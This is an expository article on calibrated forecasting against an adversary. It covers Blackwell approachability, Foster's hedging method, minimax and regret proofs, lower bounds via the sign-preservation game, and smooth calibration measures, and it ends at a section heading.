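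A forecaster needs very little randomness to stay calibrated against an adversary. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method that only ever randomizes between two neighbouring forecasts, so that it "only hides the last digit of the forecast". The method is almost identical to the first algorithm Foster and Vohra found in 1991, whose original proof was very long. Several other proofs had appeared by 1999, and Mannor and Stoltz gave a ten-line proof in 2010.

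### Calibration as a game with vector payoffs

The short proofs use a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about games in which the payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The theorem applies because the forecaster has to control many errors at once, one for each probability used.

The forecaster first agrees to use only the probabilities $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. With $m = 10$, these are the multiples of 10%. When the forecast is $i/m$ and the outcome is $y$, the forecaster receives a vector with one entry for each possible forecast. The entry for the forecast used is $y - i/m$, and all the others are 0:

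$$v(i, y) = \bigl(0, \dots, 0,\; y - \tfrac{i}{m},\; 0, \dots, 0\bigr).$$

If the forecast is 70%, its entry is $+0.3$ on a wet day and $-0.7$ on a dry one. Adding up the vectors over all rounds gives each forecast's residual $R_i$, which is the number of wet days minus the number forecast on the days it was used. The absolute values of the residuals add up to the cumulative calibration error, and those of the average vector's entries add up to the average calibration error. The forecaster is therefore well calibrated when the average vector is close to zero.

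John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to ordinary games with a single payoff. It shows that if a player could secure a certain expected payoff after learning how the opponent will randomize, they can secure the same payoff without learning this, by randomizing well themselves.

This is no longer true with vector payoffs. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wants the two numbers to be equal. The first player can easily do this if they know the opponent's number, but no fixed choice works against every opponent.

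If the players meet repeatedly, however, the first player can make the averages of the two numbers agree, for example by repeating the opponent's last number each time. The two running totals then never differ by more than 1, so after 1,000 rounds the averages differ by at most 0.001.

Blackwell's theorem says when this is possible in general. A set of vectors is approachable if the player can make the distance between the average payoff and the set shrink to zero, whatever the opponent does. The set must be closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The theorem states:

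*A closed convex set is approachable if and only if, for every way in which the opponent might randomize, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set.*

The condition is necessary because if the player had no such reply to some way of randomizing, the opponent could randomize that way in every round and keep the average payoff away from the set. The condition is also sufficient, which is surprising because it only concerns replies chosen after learning the opponent's probabilities, and a player using the theorem never learns them.

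For calibration, the target is the set of vectors whose entries' absolute values sum to at most $1/(2m)$. If the forecaster knew that the adversary would make it rain with probability $q$, the forecaster could name the nearest grid point, $i/m$. The expected payoff would then be $q - i/m$ in the entry for that grid point and 0 elsewhere. This vector is in the target because no number between 0 and 1 is more than $1/(2m)$ from the nearest grid point. For example, if $q$ is 43% and the grid has steps of 10%, the forecaster says 40%, and the expected payoff in that entry is 0.03, within the limit of 0.05.

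So the condition holds and the target is approachable. A forecaster restricted to multiples of 10% can bring the average calibration error down to about five percentage points, and one restricted to multiples of 1% can bring it down to about half a point. No forecaster can guarantee a smaller error on a fixed grid. For example, if an adversary makes it rain with probability 45% every day, a forecaster restricted to multiples of 10% cannot get the error below five percentage points.

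Mannor and Stoltz showed that the same argument works for events with more than two outcomes, but the grid of possible forecasts grows quickly. A grid in steps of 10% has 11 forecasts for rain or no rain and 66 for rain, snow or neither.

### The half-space strategy

Blackwell's proof also gives the forecaster a strategy. The average payoff so far is a point in space, and the target is a small region around the origin. If the average is outside the target, the forecaster finds the nearest point of the target and draws a plane through it, perpendicular to the line joining the two points. Because the target is convex, all of it lies on the plane or on the far side of it from the average. The forecaster then randomizes the next forecast so that the expected payoff also lies there, whether or not it rains.

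Such a choice always exists. Distance from the wall is a single number, so this one round is an ordinary zero-sum game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. For every chance of rain, the forecaster has a reply whose expected payoff is in the target and therefore beyond the wall. By the theorem, a single way of randomizing then works against every chance of rain.

Each new payoff moves the average towards the target or, at worst, sideways. Sideways steps can still increase the distance, but only slowly. If a person starts at home and takes one-metre steps, always at right angles to the direction of home, they are $\sqrt{T}$ metres away after $T$ steps, by Pythagoras's theorem. The distance for the total payoff therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$ at worst, and the distance for the average, which is the total divided by $T$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

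### One round by hand

For rain forecasts, the choice in each round needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10% and the record includes these two lines:

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Number forecast | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

It has rained too often after forecasts of 40% and not often enough after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster wants the next error to go in the opposite direction from the old residual, so the product of the two is a useful measure. Adding an error $\delta$ to a residual $R$ changes $R^2$ by $2R\delta + \delta^2$. Since $\delta^2$ is never more than 1, the squared residual can grow much only if $R\delta$ is large and positive.

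If the forecaster says 40% and it rains, the new entry is $+0.6$ and the product is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. If the forecaster says 50% and it stays dry, the product is $-1 \times -0.5 = 0.5$. An adversary who knew the forecast could always pick the bad outcome. The forecaster therefore says 40% with chance 1/3 and 50% with chance 2/3, so that chance times residual is the same size for both forecasts:

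$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.$$

| Forecast | Product if it rains | Product if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for certain | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| 50% for certain | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 40% with chance 1/3, 50% with chance 2/3 | +0.067 | +0.067 |

For the random forecast, the expected product on a wet day is $\tfrac{1}{3}(2)(0.6) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1)(0.5) = 0.067$. On a dry day it is $\tfrac{1}{3}(2)(-0.4) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1)(-0.5) = 0.067$, so the adversary's choice does not affect the expected product.

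Foster and Hart call this forecast-hedging. If some residual is exactly zero, the forecaster can use that forecast for certain, and the product is zero. Otherwise, a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists. The residual at 0% can't be negative, because the number of rainy days can't be negative, and the residual at 100% can't be positive, because it can't rain on more days than there were. The sign must therefore change from plus to minus between some pair of neighbouring forecasts.

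The method uses only the past record. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting" instead of forecasting, since the forecaster repairs the past record instead of predicting the weather. This makes calibration an awkward way to judge experts.

### Removing the remaining error

The remaining 0.067 comes from the distance of 0.1 between the two forecasts. In general it is

$$\frac{|R_i|\,|R_{i+1}|}{|R_i| + |R_{i+1}|} \times \frac{1}{m},$$

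so it grows with the residuals. With residuals of $+200$ and $-100$ it would be 6.7 in every round. Because of this, hedging with the raw residuals only brings the average calibration error down to the order of $1/\sqrt{m}$, according to Foster and Hart, which is much worse than the $1/(2m)$ that Blackwell's theorem promises.

Foster's 1999 method avoids the problem by allowing each forecast a margin of half a grid step. On the grid used here, 40% counts as correct if it rained on between 35% and 45% of the days with that forecast, and 50% counts as correct between 45% and 55%. (Foster's own forecasts are the midpoints of equal intervals, which comes to the same thing.) The forecaster then hedges only the part of each residual that goes beyond the margin. This excess is

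$$a_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; |R_i| - \frac{n_i}{2m}\Bigr),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of days with forecast $i/m$. For 40% it is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, because there were six wet days and the margin allowed up to 4.5. For 50% it is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, because there were four wet days and the margin required at least 4.5.

Both excesses are now measured from the same boundary, 45%. The forecaster says 40% with chance 1/4 and 50% with chance 3/4. If it rains, the excess at 40% would grow by 0.55 or the excess at 50% would shrink by 0.55, depending on the draw. The expected product is

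$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1.5)(0.55) - \tfrac{3}{4}(0.5)(0.55) = 0.$$

On a dry day both changes are 0.45 in the opposite directions, and the expected product is again zero. If some forecast has no excess, the forecaster uses it. This is Blackwell's half-space strategy. The target is the set of records in which every observed frequency is within its margin, and the excesses give the direction from the target to the current record.

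### How fast the error shrinks

Each residual is at most its margin plus its excess, which limits how large the error can be after $T$ rounds. The margins add up to $T/(2m)$, because each round adds $1/(2m)$ to one of them. This part of the error comes from using a grid.

To bound the excesses, add up their squares. The expected product in each round is zero, so the expected sum of squares grows only through the $\delta^2$ term, which is at most 1. After $T$ rounds it is therefore at most $T$. There are $m+1$ excesses, and the sum of $m+1$ numbers whose squares add up to $T$ is largest when they are all equal, in which case it is $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$. Together,

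$$\text{expected cumulative error} \;\le\; \frac{T}{2m} + \sqrt{(m+1)\,T}.$$

The second part resembles the effect of chance. If the forecaster spread $T$ rounds evenly over $m$ forecasts, each forecast would be used in $T/m$ rounds and have a chance fluctuation of about $\sqrt{T/m}$. Adding $m$ such fluctuations gives $\sqrt{mT}$.

A finer grid reduces the first part but increases the second, because the forecaster has more residuals to keep under control. For a million rounds, the bound is as follows:

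| Grid step | Grid error | Fluctuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($m = 10$) | 50,000 | 3,317 | 53,317 |
| 1% ($m = 100$) | 5,000 | 10,050 | 15,050 |
| 0.1% ($m = 1{,}000$) | 500 | 31,639 | 32,139 |

The two parts are of the same order when $T/m$ is about $\sqrt{mT}$, so $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$. Both are then of order $T^{2/3}$, and the total is about $1.5\,T^{2/3}$. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, describes this as the classical rate, which was the best known until Dagan and colleagues improved on it slightly in 2025.

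The bound of 15,050 is small compared with the error of at least 500,000 that Dawid's adversary forces on any deterministic forecaster in a million rounds. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. The average error is at most about $1.5/T^{1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as many rounds. After 1,000 daily forecasts, almost three years, the bound is still about 15 percentage points. Bringing it down to one point would take about 3.4 million days, or more than 9,000 years. These figures are upper limits on the error for the worst possible weather, so the method may do much better on an ordinary record.

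The forecaster also needs to know $T$ to choose the grid. If the game has no fixed end, the forecaster can divide it into longer and longer stages, each with a finer grid than the last. Mannor and Stoltz use this standard technique to shrink the average error to zero, whereas a fixed grid would leave it at $1/(2m)$.

### Hart's minimax proof

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a shorter argument in 1995 and wrote it up formally in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022). His argument uses the minimax theorem once, for the whole game, while Blackwell's strategy uses it in every round.

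If the number of rounds is fixed and there are finitely many possible forecasts, the forecaster has a finite number of deterministic strategies, each a complete plan for what to forecast after every possible history. The adversary also has a finite number of plans. If the forecaster's loss is the average calibration error at the end, this is an ordinary game with a single payoff, although an enormous one. Either player can choose a plan at random.

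By the minimax theorem, the following two statements are equivalent for any level of error:

- For every strategy of the adversary, there is a forecasting strategy that keeps the expected error to that level.
- There is a forecasting strategy that keeps the expected error to that level against every strategy of the adversary.

The forecaster needs the second, but the first is much easier to prove because the forecaster can assume it knows the adversary's strategy. Even if the adversary randomizes, the forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain, given everything that has happened so far, and announce the nearest allowed forecast.

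Suppose the allowed forecasts are the midpoints of $N$ equal intervals and the game lasts $N^3$ rounds. Rounding to the nearest midpoint adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the average error. The rest of the error is luck, since it may rain more or less often than the correct chances would suggest. The variance of a single outcome is at most 1/4, so the expected fluctuation over $n$ days with the same forecast is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}$. Over all $N$ forecasts, the fluctuations add up to at most

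$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{N \times N^3} = \tfrac{1}{2}N^2,$$

which is $1/(2N)$ per round. The total average error is therefore at most $1/N$. With ten forecasts and 1,000 rounds, for example, some strategy keeps the expected average error to ten percentage points. Since $N$ is $T^{1/3}$, the cumulative error is at most $T/N = T^{2/3}$, the same rate as before.

The proof shows that this strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. Even with three possible forecasts and 27 rounds, a deterministic plan must specify a forecast for each of 134,217,727 possible records of past weather, so there are $3^{134{,}217{,}727}$ plans, too many to solve the game directly. Zhang makes the same point about newer proofs that start from Hart's idea, and gives an efficient algorithm for one of them. Foster's method already achieves the classical rate with only a short table of residuals and one random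 draw per day.

### Calibration and regret

Abernethy and colleagues connected Blackwell's theorem to a large body of work on learning from repeated decisions. They consider online linear optimization, in which a learner repeatedly picks a point from a fixed convex set and then sees the loss of every point for that round. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single point in hindsight. For any sequence of losses, a no-regret method keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the regret per round shrinks to zero.

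Calibration becomes a problem of this kind if the forecaster imagines a gambler betting against the forecasts. Before each round, the gambler places a bet $\theta_i$ between $-1$ and $1$ on every possible forecast, and wins $\theta_i$ times that forecast's new entry if the forecaster uses it. A bet of $+1$ on 70% is thus a bet that it will rain on more than 70% of the days with that forecast. In hindsight, the best fixed bets would have been $+1$ on every forecast with a positive residual and $-1$ on every forecast with a negative one. They would have won

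$$\max_{-1 \le \theta_i \le 1} \sum_i \theta_i R_i = \sum_i |R_i|,$$

which is exactly the cumulative calibration error.

The forecaster simulates a gambler who uses a no-regret method, and makes sure that this gambler wins very little. If the gambler bets $+1$ on 40% and $-1$ on 50%, for example, the forecaster uses each with chance 1/2. The gambler's expected winnings are $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.05$ on a wet day and $\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.05$ on a dry day. Because no bet is larger than 1, a similar choice always keeps the expected winnings to $1/(2m)$ per round, however large the residuals become. The gambler therefore wins at most $T/(2m)$ in total, and the best fixed bets would have won more than this only by the amount of the gambler's regret. So

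$$\text{cumulative calibration error} \;\le\; \frac{T}{2m} + \text{regret}.$$

The regret is of order $\sqrt{mT}$, which gives the same balance and the same $T^{2/3}$ as Foster's method. The gambler can use a very simple method, moving the bets a small step in the direction of the payoff vector after each round and returning any bet that passes $1$ or $-1$ to that limit. The forecaster then has to find two neighbouring forecasts where the bets change from positive to negative, which takes about ten comparisons on a grid of 1,000 forecasts. Abernethy and colleagues describe this as the first efficient algorithm for calibration, since the time per round of earlier methods grew as a power of the number of grid points.

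Abernethy and colleagues also proved the converse, that any method for approaching a set can be turned into a no-regret method. The payoff vector records the learner's loss and the losses of all the alternatives, and the target set contains the vectors in which the learner's loss is no greater than that of any fixed choice. Blackwell's condition holds because a learner who knew the losses in advance could pick the point with the smallest loss. Blackwell had noticed a special case of this reduction in the 1950s, but according to their paper, many researchers still thought approachability was strictly more powerful than regret minimization.

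### Other guarantees from the same method

Changing the payoff vector changes the guarantee. Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, use this to cover forecasts of quantities such as temperature. One of their vectors has an entry for each of several points in the forecast distribution. Driving the vector's average to zero ensures that, for example, the temperature falls below the forecast median on half of the days. In their version the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster can still succeed because the payoffs change only gradually with the forecast, so Dawid's trick of switching the outcome at exactly 50% no longer works.

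In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2026) apply the theorem to forecasts that give a range, such as one that should contain the next day's electricity demand 90% of the time. A forecaster could meet that standard by giving the widest possible range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth, which would be as unhelpful as repeating the base rate of rain. Their payoff vector therefore records both whether the range contained the outcome and how wide it was. No method can guarantee usefully narrow ranges against a fully adversarial opponent. Their strategy still achieves the right coverage in that case, and it gives narrower ranges when the data are closer to random draws from a stable source.

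## How small the error can be made

Foster's method keeps the cumulative calibration error to the order of $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, or 1% of the rounds. If the error grew like $\sqrt{T}$ instead, the corresponding figure would be 1,000, or 0.1%. The average error shrinks to zero for any exponent below 1, and it shrinks faster when the exponent is smaller. These rates leave out constant factors, so errors of $5\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{T}/5$ have the same rate. Nobody yet knows the smallest achievable exponent.

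### Why coin tosses are not the worst case

The simplest adversary tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether it will be wet. The forecaster does best by saying 50% every time, but over a million days the number of wet days still differs from 500,000 by about 400 on average. This gives a lower bound of order $T^{1/2}$ on the error over $T$ days. It was the best known bound for two decades, until Qiao and Valiant (2020) raised it to $T^{0.528}$ in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*.

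To see why this was hard, suppose the adversary divides a million days into 100 periods of 10,000 days, with a 1% chance of rain in the first period, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who states the true chance uses 100 different forecasts, each with its own random fluctuation, and the fluctuations add up to an error of about 3,100 events. If $T$ days are divided into $T^{1/3}$ periods, this error grows like $T^{2/3}$. But a forecaster who says 50.5% every day has only one fluctuation, and an error of about 330 events.

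Qiao and Valiant counter this trick by having the adversary stop early. After the first 25 periods, every day has been forecast at 50.5% but it has rained on only about 13% of them, so the error is about 94,000 events. If the adversary makes every later day dry, that error can never shrink. More generally, the adversary can add up the positive and negative residuals separately, then repeat whichever outcome increases the larger total. Whenever the adversary stops, this preserves at least half of the error at that point.

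The forecaster can also cancel old errors by deliberately making new ones in the opposite direction. Suppose a coin decides the weather for 300 days, and it rains on 140 of them. A forecaster who said 50% throughout has a residual of $-10$. If the next 300 days are certain to be wet, the forecaster can keep saying 50% for 20 of them. Each of these obviously wrong forecasts adds $0.5$, so together they bring the residual back to zero and make the record perfect.

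To prevent this, the adversary can "sidestep". If it has rained too often after forecasts of 50%, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so that forecasting 50% again would increase the surplus. The next change is to 62.5% or 87.5%, depending on the new residual. But each change halves the range of chances still safe for the adversary. After 20 changes, the range is less than one millionth wide, and the forecaster can use a single forecast for the rest of the game. To force a much larger error, the adversary needs more periods than this and has to let the forecaster undo some of the accumulated error.

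### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced this struggle to a board game. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, changed the rules slightly so that players can use a cell again once it is empty. The board is a row of $n$ empty cells, and the players are a pointer and a labeler. In each round:

1. The pointer picks an empty cell or ends the game.
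2. The labeler may delete any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right.
3. The labeler puts a plus or a minus in the cell.

The pointer wants as many signs as possible on the board at the end, and the labeler wants as few as possible.

The cells stand for chances of rain, from low on the left to high on the right. The pointer plays the adversary and chooses the chance of rain for the next period. A plus in a cell means that it rained more often than forecast when the forecast was near that chance, and a minus means that it rained less often. The deletion rule represents the forecaster covering up past errors. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 60%, the forecaster can repair the record by saying 60% in periods when the true chance is lower. So when the pointer picks a cell, any plus to its right and any minus to its left can be deleted.

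Here are four moves on a board of seven cells:

| Pointer picks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | | | | + | | | |
| Cell 6 | | | | + | | − | |
| Cell 5 | | | | + | + | − | |
| Cell 7 | | | | + | + | | + |

The pointer moves right after a plus and left after a minus, halving the available range each time. This preserves the first three signs, whatever the labeler does. By the fourth move, no safe cells remain. If the pointer picks cell 7, the labeler can delete the minus in cell 6, so the board still has three signs. The pointer could now reuse cell 6, but would then lose the plus in cell 7.

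Halving needs 7 cells to save three signs and 255 cells to save eight. Qiao and Valiant did better by nesting boards. With a 255-cell board inside each cell of another, the pointer has 65,025 cells and can save more than 20 signs in 64 rounds, compared with 15 by halving alone. Repeating the nesting gives the exponent 0.528.

### From surviving signs to calibration error

The adversary turns the game into weather by giving each round its own period of days. For example, a million days could be split into 100 periods of 10,000 days, with 100 cells in the game. The adversary uses the pointer's strategy to pick the chance of rain for each period, and records the sign of the forecaster's error.

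If the forecaster stays close to the true chance, luck still leaves an error of order $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ events. Being wrong by about one percentage point throughout the period also produces an error of about 100 events, because $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$. Each sign that survives to the end represents an error of this size that the forecaster had no good opportunity to correct. If all 100 signs survived, the total error would be of order 10,000 events, which is $T^{2/3}$. So if the pointer could always save a fixed share of the signs on large boards, the classical rate would be the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

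Dagan and colleagues proved that the pointer can't do this. On a board of $n$ cells, the labeler can hold the number of signs that survive after $n$ rounds to the order of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, for some constant $\varepsilon$ above zero. The labeler divides the board into halves, then quarters, and so on. A pointer who keeps switching between the halves loses signs each time, because a move on the right can erase every minus on the left, and a move on the left can erase every plus on the right. A pointer who works on the left for a long time and then stays on the right loses only the minuses on the left. The labeler responds by favouring minuses on the right, which limits the total of each kind of sign.

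Dagan and colleagues also showed how to turn the labeler's strategy into a forecasting method. As in Hart's minimax proof, they first assume that the forecaster knows today's chance of rain. The forecaster looks for an earlier error to offset. If there is none, the forecaster predicts a number slightly below or above the true chance, depending on which sign the labeler would place. This deliberately creates a small error in the direction that will be easier to offset later. The forecaster then needs fewer distinct forecasts, so fewer random fluctuations add up. The resulting error is of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$, the first improvement on the classical rate.

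The same paper raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$. This bound holds even if the adversary chooses the whole sequence of weather in advance, without seeing any forecasts, whereas Qiao and Valiant's adversary had to react to them.

Dagan and colleagues gave no value for $\varepsilon$ and no practical way to compute the forecasts. In July 2026 Zhang gave a method that runs in polynomial time. It replaces the unknown chance of rain with an estimate and uses a Blackwell-style correction to stop the estimates from drifting away from the outcomes. Its running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, which is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ steps for a million rounds.

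In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson obtained an exponent of 0.662942288, the first explicit one below 2/3. They simplified the labeler's strategy from four phases to two, which made it practical to search for good parameters by computer. They also reduced the number of board games that the forecaster plays at once from order $(\log T)^2$ to order $\log T$. Their proof returns to the minimax argument, so it doesn't give an efficient method.

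| Result | Kind of bound | Rate | Rate at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | Lower | $T^{0.5}$ | 1,000 |
| Qiao and Valiant | Lower | $T^{0.528}$ | 1,472 |
| Dagan and colleagues | Lower | $T^{0.54389}$ | 1,834 |
| Dai and Fishelson | Upper | $T^{0.662942288}$ | 9,498 |
| Foster and Vohra | Upper | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

The last column ignores constants, so it compares rates, not actual errors. Even on that basis, the new upper bound is only 5% lower than the old one at a million rounds, and it would be half as large only after about $10^{81}$ rounds. The discovery matters because it shows that the exponent can be lower than 2/3, but it is not a reason to abandon Foster's much simpler method.

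Multicalibration also requires forecasts to match observed frequencies within subgroups that may overlap, and its smallest achievable exponent is 2/3. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ with only three non-overlapping groups, provided that group membership can depend on the forecast as well as on the case. Existing methods match this rate up to logarithmic factors.

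### A fragile measure

All of these bounds concern an error that can jump when the forecasts hardly change. Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days. If the forecaster says 50% every day, the error is zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.0001% on the first day, 50.0002% on the second, and so on up to 50.1%, no forecast has moved by more than a tenth of a percentage point, but no two are now the same. Each day then adds about 0.5 to the error, for a total of about 500 events.

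Grouping the forecasts into bins fixes this example but moves the problem to the edges of the bins. If two bins meet at 50%, a forecaster who says 49.9% on the wet days and 50.1% on the dry ones has an error of 501 events. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, note that there is also no general agreement on how to choose the bins.

The smooth calibration error avoids the jump by treating nearby forecasts as nearly the same. Its definition is

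$$\text{smCE} = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t),$$

where $f$ takes values between $-1$ and $1$, and $f(p)$ and $f(p')$ never differ by more than $|p - p'|$. The function $f$ plays the role of the gambler's bets $\theta_i$ in the argument that links calibration to regret, except that the gambler must now place almost the same bet on 50% as on 50.1%. In the example of the 1,000 slightly different forecasts, the gambler then wins less than one event, since the surpluses on wet days and the shortfalls on dry days nearly cancel.

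Another remedy is to ask how much the forecasts would have to change to become perfect. The distance from calibration is the smallest total change that would make them perfectly calibrated for the outcomes that occurred:

$$\text{distance} = \min_{q} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t|,$$

where $q$ runs over all perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts. In the example, changing every forecast back to 50% costs a total of 0.5, so the distance is at most half an event. It is never more than the ordinary error, because replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when it was used gives a perfectly calibrated record and costs exactly that much.

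*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) introduced this distance for forecasts over a population, and Qiao and Zheng adapted it to forecasts made one at a time. The smooth error is at most twice the distance. Qiao and Zheng proved that the distance is at most a constant times the smooth error plus a term of order at most $\sqrt{T}$.

### A deterministic forecaster that works

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple method that uses no randomness. The method starts from an imaginary forecaster who can see one step ahead.

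The forecasts lie on a grid with steps of $1/m$. Each day the imaginary forecaster finds two neighbouring grid points, the lower with a residual of at least zero and the upper with a residual of at most zero. After seeing the weather, he forecasts the upper number if it rained and the lower number if it didn't. Suppose the residuals are $+0.6$ at 40% and $-0.3$ at 50%. If it rains, the forecast is 50%, and the residual there becomes $-0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2$. If it stays dry, the forecast is 40%, and the residual there becomes $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$. The amount added to a residual always has the opposite sign to the residual, or one of them is zero, so no residual exceeds 1 in size. There are $m+1$ grid points, so the imaginary forecaster's ordinary error is at most $m+1$, however long the game lasts.

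A real forecaster can't wait for the weather, but can work out the same two neighbours in advance and say either one, for example always the lower. The real and imaginary forecasts then differ by at most $1/m$ each day, or $T/m$ in total. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \frac{T}{m} + m + 1,$$

and choosing $m = \sqrt{T}$ makes this $2\sqrt{T} + 1$. For a million rounds the grid has steps of 0.1%, and the distance is at most 2,001 events, or 0.2% of the rounds. Only the imaginary forecaster's residuals go into the calculation each day; the real forecaster's own record plays no part.

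Dawid's adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, still forces an ordinary error of at least $T/2$ on this method. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50% for 1,000 days, and it rains after every 49.9% and stays dry after every 50%. The ordinary error is about 500 events, but raising the 500 forecasts of 49.9% to 50% would make the record perfectly calibrated, with a total change of only 0.5. The adversary exploits a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, and the distance counts only the size of that difference. Randomizing between neighbouring forecasts protects a forecaster when each forecast has a separate record, but is unnecessary when their errors can offset each other.

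Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove their bound for every sequence of outcomes, so unlike the randomized guarantee, it holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

The weaker standard gives users a weaker guarantee. In the example with 49.9% and 50%, someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 50% gets wet on all 500 wet days and carries the umbrella on all 500 dry days. The forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated by either new measure, but this person would have done better by reversing the rule. Smooth calibration protects people whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast, but it can fail those who act on a sharp threshold.

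### Why the distance must grow like √T

Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can keep the distance to the order of $(\log T)^{3/2}$ against fair coin tosses. The tosses produce fluctuations of order $\sqrt{T}$, but these don't prevent a forecaster from beating $\sqrt{T}$.

Suppose that after 500,000 tosses, all forecast at 50%, there have been 350 more wet days than expected. If the forecaster now says 50.2%, which is slightly too high, the surplus disappears after about 175,000 more days. The residuals are then $+350$ at 50% and $-350$ at 50.2%. They add 700 to the ordinary error but at most $0.002 \times 350 = 0.7$ to the smooth error, because the gambler's bets on 50% and 50.2% can differ by at most 0.002. The forecaster can repeat the correction in the time that remains. So the new measures, like the ordinary one, can reward a forecaster for saying something other than the true probability.

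Qiao and Zheng found an adversary who tosses fair coins until the error is large and then repeats one outcome forever. This strategy forces a distance of order $T^{1/3}$, leaving a gap between $T^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{T}$. In November 2026, Ji and Gu closed this gap in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* with an adversary who penalizes small corrections. They developed the proof's ideas partly with OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra.

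Their adversary tracks the overall surplus $S$ (the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts) and compares it with a limit $r = \sqrt{T}/3$, which is about 333 for a million rounds.

- While $S$ is between $-r$ and $r$, the chance of rain is $q = \tfrac12 + S/(4r)$. It rises when there has been too much rain and falls when there has been too little, but always stays between 25% and 75%.
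- Once $S$ reaches $r$, it rains every day until the end. If $S$ reaches $-r$, every remaining day is dry.

After the freeze, the surplus can't shrink. A gambler who bets the same amount on every forecast wins at least $r$, so the smooth error is at least 333 events.

A forecaster who wants to avoid the freeze has to push $S$ back towards zero. When $S = 100$, the chance of rain is 57.5%, so the forecaster has to give a higher number, perhaps 57.6%. Suppose a gambler bets $\tfrac12 - p$ when the forecast is $p$, and so bets on dry weather whenever the forecast is above 50%. This gambler expects to win $(-0.076) \times (-0.001) = 0.000076$ that day. If the adversary were tossing fair coins, the same correction would mean forecasting 50.1%, and the gambler would expect to win only 0.000001. The drifting odds therefore make the gambler's expected winnings from this correction 76 times as large.

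These small winnings add up. The expected change in $S^2$ in one round is

$$q(1-q) + (q-p)^2 + 2S(q-p).$$

The first term comes from the randomness of the weather and is at least 3/16. To stop $S^2$ from growing, the forecaster must make $S(p-q)$ at least $q(1-q)/2$ on average. The gambler's expected winnings in the same round are

$$\left(\tfrac12 - p\right)(q-p) = (p-q)^2 + \frac{S(p-q)}{4r},$$

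which is then at least $q(1-q)/(8r)$ on average. Over $T$ rounds this comes to at least $\tfrac{9}{128}\sqrt{T}$, or about 70 events in a million. The forecaster thus loses either to the constant bets or to the sloping ones. Allowing for a forecaster who sometimes hits the limit and sometimes doesn't, Ji and Gu prove that the expected smooth error is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$.

The same bound holds if the adversary fixes the weather before the game. The adversary knows the forecaster's method, so it can simulate the whole game in advance and use the average of each day's possible forecasts in place of the forecast itself. Randomizing doesn't help the forecaster, because against these bets a random forecast does no better on average than its mean.

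Since the distance is at least half the smooth error, it must be at least $\tfrac{9}{310}\sqrt{T}$ for some sequence of weather. For a million rounds, this lower bound is about 29 events, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantee an upper bound of 2,001. Ji and Gu have therefore settled the exponent of $T$ for both new measures, but the upper bound on the best constant is still about 70 times the lower bound.

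## What passing a calibration test proves

The hedging methods use only past errors to keep a forecaster calibrated, so a good calibration record may reveal very little about what the forecaster knows. Dawid had raised a related problem in 1982 by asking what forecasters must believe about their own future records.

### Certain of being calibrated

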